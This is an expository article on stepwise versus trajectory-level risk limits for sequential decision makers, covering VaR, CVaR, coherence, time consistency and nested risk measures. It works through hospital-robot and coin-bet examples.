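# Stepwise and trajectory-level caution in sequential AI decision making

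## Two ways to be cautious over many steps

Stepwise caution and trajectory-level caution are two ways of limiting risk for an agent that makes many decisions in sequence, such as a robot, a trading program or an AI system doing a long task on a computer. A stepwise limit caps the risk of each action, while a trajectory-level limit applies to the complete run of actions and everything that results from it. People who deploy an agent mostly care about the complete run, because they bear the total damage. But stepwise limits are much easier to write down and check, since enforcers can look at one action at a time. Researchers in mathematical finance were the first to study whether limits on single actions also keep the complete run safe. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards and losses, have since returned to the question.

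Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples from the wards to a laboratory. At each junction it picks a corridor or a lift, but it does not fully control what happens next. The way may be clear, a bed may block it, or the lift may jam. The standard model for this kind of problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, which lifts work), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a loss for each step, here minutes of delay. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The number of steps is the horizon, T, and one complete run from first step to last is a trajectory.

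A policy is a rule that fixes the robot's action after each possible history. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, define it this way, and reserve the word "Markovian" for policies that use only the present state. Once someone has settled on a policy, every trajectory has a probability and a total loss, so the policy determines a probability distribution for the total. Trajectory-level caution is a condition on that distribution. (Losses are positive here, so bigger is worse. Some authors work with rewards and look at the lower tail, which changes the signs and nothing of substance.)

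### Putting a number on one uncertain loss

A risk measure turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Suppose the robot's quickest route uses an old service lift. With probability 0.90 the lift causes no delay, with probability 0.08 it causes a 10-minute delay, and with probability 0.02 it jams and causes a 100-minute delay. The mean delay is 2.8 minutes. This is a fair summary for budgeting robot time over ten thousand trips, but a poor one for a patient, because it doesn't show the 2% chance that their sample will be delayed by 100 minutes.

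Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. Zero is too small to be the 5% VaR, because the delay exceeds zero 10% of the time. The delay exceeds 10 minutes only 2% of the time, so the 5% VaR is 10 minutes. It would still be 10 minutes if a jam caused a 1,000-minute delay.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called average value-at-risk or expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst 5% of lift rides consists of the 2% with jams and 3% from the 8% with ten-minute delays, so the 5% CVaR is (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 46 minutes. If a jam took 1,000 minutes instead of 100, the CVaR would be 406 minutes.

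The ten-minute delays have to be split because including all or none of them averages over the wrong share of outcomes. Averaging over all delays of 10 minutes or more gives 28, which describes the worst 10%. Averaging over the jams alone gives 100, which describes the worst 2%. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* says that CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the VaR. For both discrete and continuous losses, CVaR is the minimum, over all numbers t, of t + E[max(loss − t, 0)] / α. In the lift example the minimum is at t = 10, the VaR, where the formula gives 10 + (0.02 × 90) / 0.05 = 46 again.

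What should one ask of a risk measure? Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called any measure that has all of them coherent:

- Monotonicity: if one loss is at least as large as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation: adding a certain 5 minutes to every outcome adds 5 to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
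- Subadditivity: the risk of two losses together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Shapiro and Li put convexity in the place of subadditivity, which comes to the same thing once positive homogeneity holds.

CVaR is coherent but VaR is not, and a simple example of VaR's failure shows how stepwise caution can go wrong. Suppose the robot must pass two doors, each with an independent 3% chance of sticking and delaying it by 100 minutes. The 5% VaR of each door alone is zero, so a planner who checked them one by one would find no risk. But the chance that at least one door sticks is 5.91%, so the 5% VaR of the two together is 100 minutes. The 5% CVaR is 60 minutes for each door and about 102 for both together, which is less than the sum of 120.

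VaR has the advantage of being less sensitive than CVaR to rare, extreme losses. Shapiro and Li show that moving an arbitrarily small probability to a sufficiently large loss can raise CVaR by any amount, while VaR hardly changes as long as that probability is smaller than α. This sensitivity makes CVaR harder to estimate from a short record, but it is also the reason to use CVaR when rare disasters are the only concern.

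A risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the largest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. In symbols, risk(Z) = max E_Q[Z], with Q ranging over the set. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) states this as a theorem, and much of the theory of sequential risk relies on it. For CVaR at level α, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. The worst distribution in the set raises the chance of a jam from 0.02 to 0.40, puts the remaining 0.60 on the ten-minute delay and gives the clean ride probability zero. The expected delay is 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 10 = 46 minutes, the same as before.

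A larger set makes the measure more cautious. The measure is the plain mean, 2.8, if the set holds only the original distribution, and the worst case, 100, if it holds every distribution over the three possible delays. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, list both as coherent, along with CVaR and a measure that adds to the mean a multiple of the average overshoot above it (5.32 for the lift, with a multiple of one). The worst distribution can be picked only once for a single loss, but for a sequence of losses it can be picked once for the whole trajectory or again at every step, and the choice can matter a great deal.

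### What "stepwise" can mean

The coherent risk measures introduced in 1999 were designed to assess risk at a single point in time (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016, *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures*). The most direct way to use one on a sequence of decisions is to apply it once, at the start, to the trajectory's total loss, which is called static risk. Trajectory-level caution usually means a static limit, such as "the 5% CVaR of the total delay must stay below 90 minutes".

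Stepwise caution is harder to pin down, because the phrase covers at least three different things.

Caution can mean limiting the current step's own loss or chance of failure. Before each action, the agent or a supervisor considers how bad that action could be and ignores the rest of the trajectory. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) give a learning agent a similar objective, the long-run average of the risk of each step's reward.

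Stepwise caution can also mean that the agent tests the risk of everything still to come, repeating the test at each step with the same measure and level. According to Iancu and colleagues, this is the prevalent approach among practitioners. Banks, for instance, calculate a ten-day VaR at the 1% level, assuming the portfolio does not change. Each test starts afresh, so the repeated test is not a trajectory-level limit, although it is easy to mistake for one because it covers later steps too. A hundred minutes already lost do not count in the next test, and the outcomes that make up the worst 5% from the current step may differ from those that made up the worst 5% from the start. A policy can therefore pass at every later step and still fail at the start. The literature discusses this problem under the name "time consistency".

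Finally, caution can mean using a nested risk measure, which is calculated backward from the last step. A one-step risk measure turns the last loss into a number. We add that number to the previous step's loss, apply the one-step measure to the sum, and repeat back to the first step. For two steps, nested risk is risk(first loss + risk(second loss, given what happened first)).

The repeated test and the nested measure are easy to confuse because both apply the same risk measure at every step. The repeated test applies it to the full distribution of the remaining loss, while the nested measure uses only the next step and the risk values already computed for the states it may lead to. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) compares the two for a loss that arrives at the end. Starting from one set of distributions, a risk manager can recompute the worst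 expectation of the final result at each date, or work backwards, taking at each date the worst expectation of the value found for the following date. The two procedures agree only if the set has a special structure, which the set behind CVaR lacks.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, simulated an agent crossing a grid from the bottom left corner to a goal on the right, with a lava pit along the bottom row and moves that sometimes went astray. They compared static risk, the repeated test and the nested measure at the same CVaR level, and the agent behaved differently under each. The nested agent went straight up to the top of the grid before turning towards the goal. The static agent took a riskier route early on and, having survived, kept further from the pit towards the end. The agent with the repeated test was less conservative than the nested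 one and did not grow more careful late in the journey. Describing an agent as "cautious at the 5% level" is therefore incomplete without stating what the 5% applies to.

### What follows for the total

If a policy meets a stepwise limit after every history that can occur, what does that imply about the distribution of the total loss?

Ideally, the answer would be a usable bound on the total that does not rule out too many good policies. It can fail to meet either requirement, as an example with two lifts shows. Suppose the robot's route uses two independent lifts like the one above, each with a 5% CVaR of 46.

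| Quantity for the two-lift trip | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Mean total delay | 5.6 |
| 5% CVaR of each lift's own delay | 46 |
| 5% CVaR of the total delay (static risk) | 84 |
| Nested 5% CVaR | 92 |

The static figure, 84 minutes, is the average delay over the worst 5% of trips. At least one lift jams in 3.96% of all trips, both lifts cause ten-minute delays in another 0.64%, and the remaining 0.40% are trips with a single ten-minute delay. The nested figure is 92 minutes, because the first lift contributes 46 minutes and the second contributes another 46 whatever happened at the first.

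Suppose the hospital wants the 5% CVaR of the whole trip to be at most 50 minutes, and its engineers program the robot to check each lift against that limit. Each lift passes with a CVaR of 46 minutes, but the CVaR of the whole trip is 84 minutes, so the stepwise limit is too lax.

Suppose instead that the hospital can tolerate 90, and the engineers check the nested value. The trip meets the hospital's own standard at 84, but the robot turns it down because the nested value is 92. Here the stepwise method is too strict. The gap is modest in this case, and Iancu and colleagues note that nested CVaR is not always the larger of the two. But the stepwise method can also be absurdly strict. In a small decision tree from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), an agent with a nested 10% CVaR accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

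Limits on each step's own loss can also be too strict. One of the tasks that Rojas and Lee use to test their agents has two "worlds" to stay in. Put in terms of losses, the red world gives a loss of about 0.7 at every step, while the blue world gives about 1.0 or about 0.2 with equal chance, which averages 0.6. An agent that minimises the 10% CVaR of each step's own loss prefers red, where that figure is roughly 0.79, against 1.07 in blue. But if the blue draws are independent, good and bad steps largely cancel over a long stay. Over 100 steps, the 10% CVaR of the total is about 67 in blue and 71 in red, so the agent has picked the world with both the worse average and the worse tail. If a single draw at the start set the blue loss for the entire run, each step's loss would have the same distribution as before, but the 10% CVaR of the total in blue would be about 101, and red would be the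 cautious choice.

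## Why passing a risk test at every later step does not mean passing it at the start

According to Iancu and colleagues, practitioners like the repeated test, which applies the same measure afresh at every date, because they have only one measure to specify, can calibrate it from data, and can use it unchanged across very different businesses. But with CVaR, a plan can fail the test today even if it will pass tomorrow whatever happens in between, as a bet on a coin shows.

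### A plan that passes tomorrow and fails today

Suppose the 50% CVaR of the loss must not exceed zero. The agent tosses a fair coin. After heads it loses nothing. After tails it loses 10 with probability 1/4 and gains 10 with probability 3/4.

After heads, the CVaR is zero. After tails, the worst half of the outcomes consists of the 1/4 chance of losing 10 and another 1/4 in which the agent gains 10, so the CVaR is again zero and the bet passes the test in both states.

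Before the toss, the agent has a 1/8 chance of losing 10, a 1/2 chance of breaking even and a 3/8 chance of gaining 10. The worst half of the outcomes now consists of the 1/8 chance of losing 10 and a 3/8 chance of breaking even. The CVaR is (1/8 × 10) / (1/2) = 2.5, so the bet fails the risk test.

After tails, the loss makes up only part of the worst half of outcomes. Gains make up the rest and cancel the loss. Before the toss, the zeros that follow heads take the place of those gains in the worst half, so nothing cancels the loss. The same problem can occur without gains. Adding a loss of 10 to every outcome gives a sure loss of 10 after heads, and a 1/4 chance of losing 20 and otherwise nothing after tails. The CVaR is then 10 in both states but 12.5 at the start.

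### Time consistency

The property that CVaR lacks here is time consistency, which some authors call dynamic consistency. Let X and Y be two uncertain total losses, and write ρₜ(X) for the risk of X at date t, given everything that has happened up to then. The measures are time consistent if, for every date and every pair of losses,

ρₜ₊₁(X) ≥ ρₜ₊₁(Y) in every state implies ρₜ(X) ≥ ρₜ(Y).

The coin bet violates this when we compare it with a sure loss of 1. Tomorrow the sure loss is riskier in both states, with a risk of 1 against the bet's 0, but today the bet is riskier, with a risk of 2.5 against the sure loss's 1.

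For a measure that rates a sure loss at its own size, the condition is equivalent to a formula, ρₜ(X) = ρₜ(ρₜ₊₁(X)). To see why, let Y be a loss that equals, in each of tomorrow's states, the risk of X in that state. Tomorrow X and Y are equally risky everywhere, so a consistent measure must rate them equally today. Today's figure can therefore depend on X only through tomorrow's figures. For the coin bet those are 0 and 0, so a consistent measure would have to give 0 today as well. (The nested measures of the previous section satisfy the formula by construction.)

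*Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier, 2019) proves the equivalence in its title under very weak assumptions and illustrates it with two prospects, each with four equally likely losses. Prospect A has losses of 3 and 3 in the first state and 2 and 1 in the second. Prospect B has losses of 1 and 3 in the first state and 2 and 2 in the second. For both prospects, the 50% CVaR will be 3 in the first state and 2 in the second, but at the start it is 3 for A and 2.5 for B. The starting CVaR therefore can't be calculated from the later values alone.

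The idea is older than modern risk measures. Gérard and colleagues trace it to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s on people who plan their future consumption. A plan is consistent if the planner still follows it after reconsidering it later. Riedel (2004), in *Dynamic coherent risk measures*, made consistency an axiom for coherent measures, requiring that judgements at different dates not contradict each other. Berend Roorda, Hans Schumacher and Jacob Engwerda developed a similar condition in a 2005 paper on acceptability measures.

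Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007) then showed, in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle*, that a coherent measure is time consistent exactly when the set of distributions behind it is stable. A set is stable if following one of its distributions up to some date and a different one from then on always gives a distribution that is also in the set. They showed that stability is also equivalent to Bellman's principle, which allows a planner to solve a problem backward from the last step. Economists call stable sets rectangular.

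### A plan that passes today and fails tomorrow

The opposite inconsistency is also possible. Iancu and colleagues give an example, adapted from Roorda, Schumacher and Engwerda, which can be described as two tosses of a biased coin. The chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, the same for both tosses, but the agent doesn't know which. It loses 100 if the two tosses differ and nothing if they match. The risk is the larger of the expected losses under the two possible chances of heads.

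Before the first toss, the chance that the tosses will differ is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 under either bias, so the risk is 48. After heads, the agent loses if tails comes next, which is 60% likely with the coin that favours tails. The same holds with heads and tails swapped, so the risk is 60 after either result.

Compare the bet with a sure loss of 50. Before the first toss, the bet has a risk of 48, so the sure loss is riskier. After the first toss, the bet is riskier however the coin landed. A supervisor with a risk limit of 50 would therefore always let the agent start and then stop it after the first toss. The set of distributions is not stable, because a starting risk of 60 would require a coin that favours tails after heads and heads after tails, and neither coin in the set does this.

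### Which verdicts carry back to the start

The two bets fail in opposite directions, and each failure belongs to a general pattern.

For CVaR at a fixed level, the starting risk is at least the probability-weighted average of the later risks. This is because CVaR is the minimum of t + E[max(loss − t, 0)] / α over t. At the start we must choose a single t for all of tomorrow's states. Tomorrow we can choose the best t for the state we are in, which can only lower the result. So if CVaR exceeds the limit in every later state, it also exceeds the limit at the start. But CVaR can be within the limit in every later state and still exceed it at the start, because the average of the later risks is only a lower bound on the starting risk.

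Researchers disagree about this. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, write that CVaR at a constant level generally fails in both directions. But Bielecki and colleagues use an argument about sets of distributions to prove the inequality, which implies that anything rejected at every later step is also rejected at the start.

If losses are never negative and arrive only at the end, and every later state passes the test, the starting CVaR is at most 2c, where c is the limit. In each state that passes, some t between 0 and c makes the CVaR formula, t plus the average overshoot above t divided by α, come to c or less. The overshoot term is therefore at most c, and raising t to c cannot increase it. Averaging over the later states keeps this term at most c, so using t = c at the start gives a CVaR of at most 2c.

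The starting figure can come close to this bound. Suppose the limit on the 5% CVaR is 10 minutes. A robot has a 5% chance of entering a state where a 10-minute delay is certain. Otherwise, it enters a state with a 0.1% chance of a 500-minute delay. The CVaR is exactly 10 minutes in both states, but 19.3 minutes at the start. There is no such bound when gains can offset losses. For example, raising the stakes of the coin bet a hundredfold leaves the later risk figures at zero but raises the starting figure to 250.

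The biased coin shows the opposite pattern. The agent keeps the same set of distributions and updates each one on what it has seen. Under any one distribution, today's expected loss is an average of tomorrow's expected losses, and each of those is at most the highest expected loss that any distribution in the set gives for the same state. The starting risk is therefore no higher than the highest later risk. Passing the risk test in every later state then means passing it at the start, but it is possible to fail in every later state and still pass at the start, as with the 60, 60 and 48 above.

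CVaR is also a worst expectation over a set of distributions, but it behaves differently because the repeated test uses a new set at each date instead of updating the distributions in the starting set. At the 50% level, a distribution may at most double the probability of any outcome. Seen from the start, the worst distribution for the coin bet doubles the chance of the loss from 1/8 to 1/4 and gives the other 3/4 to heads. Under this distribution, the loss is certain given tails. But in tomorrow's set, the chance of a loss after tails can rise only from 1/4 to 1/2, so the set excludes the distribution that determined today's result.

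A designer could repair this by carrying every starting distribution forward. The coin bet would then have a risk of 10 after tails and fail the test there. But this repair soon turns CVaR into pure worst-case planning. On the two-lift trip of the previous section, suppose the first lift has caused no delay. The set behind the 5% CVaR contains a distribution that gives this state a tiny probability and makes a jam in the second lift certain from there. The robot would therefore have to rate the rest of the trip at 100 minutes, the worst possible outcome. The same thing happens in any state whose starting probability is 95% or less.

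### Weaker conditions, and the one a designer needs

A risk limit does not require full time consistency. Full time consistency means that any comparison between two uncertain losses that holds in every state tomorrow also holds today, whereas applying a limit only involves comparing one uncertain loss with a fixed number. Acciaio and Penner classify the conditions by what the loss is compared with. Strong consistency covers comparisons with any other loss, middle consistency covers comparisons with an amount that will be known tomorrow, and weak consistency covers only comparisons with an amount already known today. The middle and weak conditions each have an acceptance version and a rejection version. Weak acceptance consistency, for instance, means that a loss with a risk of at most c in every state tomorrow has a risk of at most c today.

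Roorda and Schumacher (2005), in *Time Consistency Conditions for Acceptability Measures*, study sequential consistency, which requires today's figure to lie between the lowest and the highest of tomorrow's. This amounts to weak acceptance and weak rejection together. They also define a still weaker property, conditional consistency, which requires that a loss be acceptable in a given future state exactly when today's test would accept the same loss set to zero in every other state. The biased coin meets this condition. The first coin bet does not, because its loss is already zero after heads, but it passes after tails and fails today.

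A designer of stepwise limits wants to use checks on later states, made during the task, to infer that the whole trajectory was within its limit at the start. This inference requires weak acceptance consistency.

| Test, repeated at every date | Passing in every later state implies passing at the start | Failing in every later state implies failing at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes |
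| VaR at a fixed level | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR at a fixed level | No | Yes |
| Worst expectation over a set, with every distribution updated | Yes | Not always |

Awkwardly, VaR has the property even though it is not coherent, while CVaR lacks it. Bielecki and colleagues prove the VaR result, which holds because the chance that the loss exceeds c, seen from the start, is the average of the chances seen from tomorrow's states. If none of those is above 5%, neither is the average. The same reasoning applies to any test that caps the expected value of a fixed function of the loss. For VaR, though, the guarantee limits only how often losses exceed c, not how large they are.

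All of this assumes that the test covers the total loss, including what the agent has already lost. If the first of the previous section's two sticking doors has stuck, the VaR of the remaining delay is still zero, so the second door passes a test of that delay alone. But the VaR of the total delay is already 100 minutes, so a test of the total would fail. A designer who prefers to test only the remaining loss has to lower the limit by whatever the agent has lost so far.

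For coherent measures, weak acceptance consistency implies the middle version. Acciaio and Penner show this by splitting the loss into tomorrow's risk figure and the remainder. The remainder has zero risk in every state tomorrow, so by weak acceptance consistency its risk today is at most zero. By subadditivity, today's risk of the whole loss is no more than today's risk of tomorrow's figure. This is often a tighter bound than the highest of tomorrow's figures.

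Financial regulators have reason to want the middle rejection version instead, which Acciaio and Penner also call prudence. A bank sets aside a reserve today and revises it tomorrow. Under a prudent measure, the possible increase in the reserve is an acceptable risk today. This guarantee helps someone who starts from today's figure and updates it, but it does not let a designer infer today's figure from tomorrow's tests. CVaR at a fixed level isn't prudent either. On the two-lift trip, the starting CVaR is 84 minutes, but the CVaR of the figure that the robot will compute after the first lift is 92 minutes.

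Acciaio and Penner give a sufficient condition under which passing stricter CVaR tests tomorrow guarantees passing today's test. The condition is that tomorrow's level in each state is no higher than today's level times the smallest factor by which any distribution in today's set can multiply that state's probability. Suppose today's level is 80% and a fair coin decides tomorrow's state. A distribution in today's set can raise the chance of heads to at most 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which leaves at least 0.375 for tails, three-quarters of the original chance. A level of 60% tomorrow, three-quarters of 80%, is therefore strict enough. With a 50% level today, the chance of tails can shrink to zero, and no positive level meets the condition. Tightening therefore fails at levels like 5%, which people use for rare disasters, unless one of tomorrow's states is almost certain.

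The exponential risk measure, (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × loss)], is easier to adjust. Acciaio and Penner show that it is fully consistent when λ stays constant. It remains acceptance consistent when λ rises over time, which makes later tests more cautious, and rejection consistent when λ falls.

### Is inconsistency irrational?

Iancu and colleagues report that critics of time inconsistency regard it as a mark of irrational behaviour. For example, suppose an agent facing a sure loss of 50 is offered the biased-coin bet, which it initially rates at 48. It would pay 1 to swap the sure loss for the bet, since 1 + 48 is less than 50. After the first toss it rates the bet at 60, so it would accept a sure loss of 59 to be rid of it. Including the 1 it paid, it loses 60 for certain instead of 50, and anyone who knew its risk measure could have predicted this before the first toss.

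Time-inconsistent risk measures also make planning computationally harder. If today's risk value depends on more than tomorrow's risk values, a planner can't break a long problem into single steps and solve them backward. It can still use such a measure, but it needs additional techniques.

However, consistency rules out most of the measures people want to use. According to Acciaio and Penner, no time-consistent family has CVaR as its starting measure. They also cite a theorem by Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer showing that if the starting measure depends only on the probability distribution of the loss, the only time-consistent choice is the exponential measure with a constant λ, including its two extremes, the mean and the worst case. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, conclude that time consistency conflicts with various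 desirable properties of risk measures. For example, full consistency would rule out a hospital's clear and sensible aim of limiting the average delay of its worst 5% of trips.

A time-consistent risk measure can still allow an inconsistent plan, one that is optimal at the start but not later. Shapiro and Pichler give the example of the worst-case measure. Suppose one branch of a robot's trip has an unavoidable delay of 100 minutes, while in the other the robot can choose a delay of 10 or 90. The worst case for the whole trip is 100 either way, so a plan that chooses 90 counts as optimal at the start, even though 10 is the better choice once the robot reaches that branch. Shapiro and Pichler prove that every optimal plan stays optimal if the measure meets a stricter condition. The condition is that when one loss is at least as risky as another in every state tomorrow, and riskier in some,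 it must be strictly riskier today.

Calling the agent irrational also doesn't settle which of its two judgements is wrong. For the biased coin, the first is hard to fault, because the chance of losing is 48% whichever coin the agent has. The later figure of 60% comes from assuming one coin after heads and the other after tails, although the agent tosses the same coin throughout. An agent that keeps to its starting judgement cannot be persuaded to make the two bad trades.

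For someone setting limits, which way the tests disagree matters more than whether they disagree. If the later tests are stricter than the starting one, as with the biased coin, the agent stops some runs it could safely have finished. If they are laxer, as with CVaR at a fixed level, a run can pass every later test even though its risk exceeded the limit at the start.

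## Nested risk compared with a single measure of the total

A nested risk measure avoids these contradictions because it calculates today's risk from tomorrow's. But the hospital or the bank usually cares about the static risk of the total loss, and limiting the nested risk is not the same as limiting that. A designer who plans with one measure but cares about the other needs to know how much the two can differ, and in which direction.

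### Working backward from the last step

For losses Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T, the nested risk is

ρ₁(Z₁ + ρ₂(Z₂ + … + ρ_T(Z_T) … )),

where ρₜ measures the risk of a single step, given everything known just before it. A planner can use the same formula to choose actions. Starting at the last step, the planner finds the action with the lowest one-step risk in each state and records that risk as the state's value. One step earlier, the planner adds the loss of that step to the value of each possible next state, applies the one-step measure to the result, and again keeps the action with the lowest figure. Writing V for the recorded values, the rule for every step is

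Vₜ(state) = the minimum over actions of risk(loss at step t + Vₜ₊₁(next state)).

Suppose the hospital robot can take a main corridor or a back corridor. The main corridor takes 2 minutes and leads to a new lift, but 4% of the time a crowd diverts the robot to the old lift. The back corridor takes 15 minutes and always leads to the new lift. The new lift always takes 5 minutes. At the old lift, the robot can either ride, with the delays given in the first section, or use a ramp, which takes 20 minutes. The one-step measure is the 5% CVaR.

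At the last step, the new lift has a value of 5. At the old lift, riding has a risk of 46 and the ramp a risk of 20, so the planner picks the ramp and gives the old lift a value of 20. At the first step, the worst 5% for the main corridor consists of the 4% chance of ending up at the old lift and a 1% chance of ending up at the new one. The CVaR of those values is (0.04 × 20 + 0.01 × 5) / 0.05 = 17, and the corridor itself adds 2, for a total of 19. The total for the back corridor is 20. The robot should therefore take the main corridor, and the ramp if the crowd diverts it.

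This plan has the lowest nested risk but not the lowest static risk. A robot in the main corridor reaches the old lift on only 4% of trips, and the lift jams on 2% of those, or 0.08% of all trips. The 5% CVaR of the total delay is 8.84 minutes if the robot rides the old lift whenever it gets there, and 19 minutes if it takes the ramp instead. In the nested calculation, the old lift counts as 46 minutes however unlikely the robot is to need it.

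Nested risk is also easy to plan with because it ignores past losses. The choice between lift and ramp depends only on the figures 46 and 20, since minutes already lost would add the same amount to both, by the translation property. By monotonicity, lowering the value of one state can never raise the figure for an earlier point in the trip. The planner can therefore solve each state once, and the work grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps. Minimising static risk is harder because, according to the lecture notes *DP for dynamic risk measures*, the planner has to include the running total of past losses in the state.

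### Why time consistency requires nesting

Every time-consistent measure is a composition of one-step measures. Iancu and colleagues present this as a central result of the field and credit it to many papers from 2004 onwards. The main step of the argument is to substitute the previous section's formula for consistent measures, ρₜ(X) = ρₜ(ρₜ₊₁(X)), into itself. This gives ρ₀(X) = ρ₀(ρ₁(X)) = ρ₀(ρ₁(ρ₂(X))), and so on to the last date. Each measure in the chain acts only on a figure that will be known one step later, so it is a one-step measure.

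In a Markov decision process, losses arrive at every step, so the condition needs a slightly different form. If two sequences of losses have the same loss now, and one is no riskier than the other from the next step on, then it must also be no riskier when judged from now. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012) recount in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* that Andrzej Ruszczyński derived the nested formula from this condition and monotonicity in 2010. They also point out that the one-step measure may still depend on the whole history, in which case the planner can't assign one value to each state.

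Ruszczyński's solution was the Markov risk measure, which depends only on the present state, the probabilities of the next states and the values assigned to those states. With such a measure, at least one optimal policy uses only the present state, and the backward calculation finds it. The nested CVaR qualifies, and Çavuş and Ruszczyński allow its level to differ from state to state. The theorem requires a chain of one-step measures, but they can differ from one another.

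The backward calculation also requires the probabilities of the next states. If the agent has to learn from experience instead, most one-step risk measures are hard to estimate because they aren't averages of what the agent observes. Ruszczyński and Zhang use a measure that is an average. The agent samples a small batch of next states, records the largest value in the batch, and averages this maximum over many batches. With batches of two, the old lift has a risk of about 5.5 minutes, compared with a mean of 2.8. For CVaR, the agent can instead treat the choice of t in the CVaR formula as part of its action.

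### Nesting is not always stricter

Iancu and colleagues found that managers distrusted nested measures as potentially too conservative, since nesting VaR, for example, means taking an extreme quantile of figures that are already extreme quantiles. Roorda and Schumacher had made a similar argument informally. An example in which the loss depends on two fair coins seems to confirm it.

Suppose the agent loses 1 if two fair coins, tossed in turn, both land tails, and nothing otherwise. If the first coin lands tails, the worst half of the remaining outcomes is a second tails, so the 50% CVaR is 1. If the first coin lands heads, the CVaR is 0. The worst half of outcomes for the first toss is tails, so the nested CVaR is 1, as if the loss were certain. But both coins land tails only a quarter of the time, so that outcome makes up half of the worst half of all outcomes, and the static CVaR is 0.5.

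In the coin bet from the previous section, by contrast, the nested value is lower than the static value. The bet's 50% CVaR was 0 after either result of the toss, so the nested value is 0, while the static value was 2.5. An agent that limits its nested risk to zero would accept the bet, although the same limit on static risk would forbid it.

Iancu and colleagues give two examples showing that the nested value can be lower or higher than the static value, even when every loss is either 0 or 1. Both examples have sixteen equally likely outcomes in four groups of four. The first step selects the group and the second selects the outcome. The risk measure is the 75% CVaR, here the average loss over the worst 75% of outcomes. In the first example, the loss is 1 in every outcome of two groups and in half the outcomes of the other two, and 0 elsewhere. The static value is 1 and the nested value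 is 8/9. In the second example, the loss is 1 in three outcomes of each of three groups, and 0 elsewhere. The static value is 3/4 and the nested value is 1.

Either measure can be higher because each covers distributions that the other does not. The static 50% CVaR covers every distribution that at most doubles the probability of each complete trajectory. The nested version applies the same limit to each outcome at each step. Two doublings can raise the probability of two tails from 1/4 to 1, while the static set allows at most 1/2. But the static set also contains a distribution that makes the loss in the coin bet certain after tails, as the previous section showed, and the nested set does not.

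Iancu and colleagues note that one coherent risk measure is at least as high as another for every possible loss exactly when its set of probability distributions contains the other's. Neither of these sets contains the other, so each measure is higher for some losses.

### Nested measures that are always lower or always higher

A designer can still get a guaranteed bound by changing some of the one-step measures. Iancu and colleagues prove their results for distortion risk measures, which are coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss. CVaR is one example.

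Using the measure at one step and the plain mean at the other always gives a lower bound on the static value. This holds in either order, but the order can affect how far the bound falls below the static value. Suppose the first toss alone decides whether the agent loses 10. The static 50% CVaR is 10. The CVaR of tomorrow's means is also 10, but the mean of tomorrow's CVaRs is only 5. If the second toss decides instead, the CVaR of the means is 5 and the mean of the CVaRs is 10.

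Using CVaR at one step and the mean at the other gives a lower bound on the static CVaR in either order. Replacing the mean with the worst case guarantees an upper bound only if the worst case comes second. In that order, the first-step CVaR covers any change that a distribution allowed by the static CVaR could make to the probabilities of the states reached after the first step, and the worst case covers any change it could make at the second. In the reverse order, the guarantee fails because such a distribution may change the second step by more than a one-step CVaR permits.

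The table compares these measures at the 50% level on the two coin examples, and at the 5% level on the first section's trip with two independent lifts.

| Measure | Coin bet | Loss of 1 if both tails | Two-lift trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR of the total | 2.5 | 0.5 | 84 |
| Mean of tomorrow's CVaRs | 0 | 0.5 | 48.8 |
| CVaR of tomorrow's means | 0 | 0.5 | 48.8 |
| Nested CVaR | 0 | 1 | 92 |
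| Worst of tomorrow's CVaRs | 0 | 1 | 146 |
| CVaR of tomorrow's worst cases | 10 | 1 | 146 |

The nested CVaR of the two-lift trip happens to exceed the static value, but only the last row is an upper bound for every possible loss. That bound is conservative, since its 146 minutes combine the CVaR of the first lift with a jam in the second that is treated as certain.

### The tightest consistent upper bound

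Iancu and colleagues show that a known construction gives the lowest coherent measure that is time consistent and never below the static one. The construction enlarges the set of distributions until it is rectangular.

The biased coin of the previous section, with a chance of heads of either 0.4 or 0.6 for both tosses, shows how. To enlarge the set, the designer lists the one-step probabilities that the original distributions allow in each state. Before the first toss, after heads and after tails, the chance of heads can be 0.4 or 0.6. The designer then permits every combination of these choices, which gives eight distributions instead of two. One of them favours tails after heads and heads after tails, the combination that the original set lacked, so the risk of the bet that the tosses will match rises from 48 to 60. (Robust planning uses sets of the same kind to describe uncertainty about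 the environment, as a later section explains.)

No coherent, time-consistent measure can do better without falling below the static risk for some loss. The set of distributions that defines any such measure is rectangular. If the measure is never below the static one, its set must contain both original distributions and, being rectangular, all eight combinations. By the same reasoning, a nested measure covers the static limit exactly when, in every state, its one-step set contains all the one-step probabilities listed for that state, which gives its designer a convenient test.

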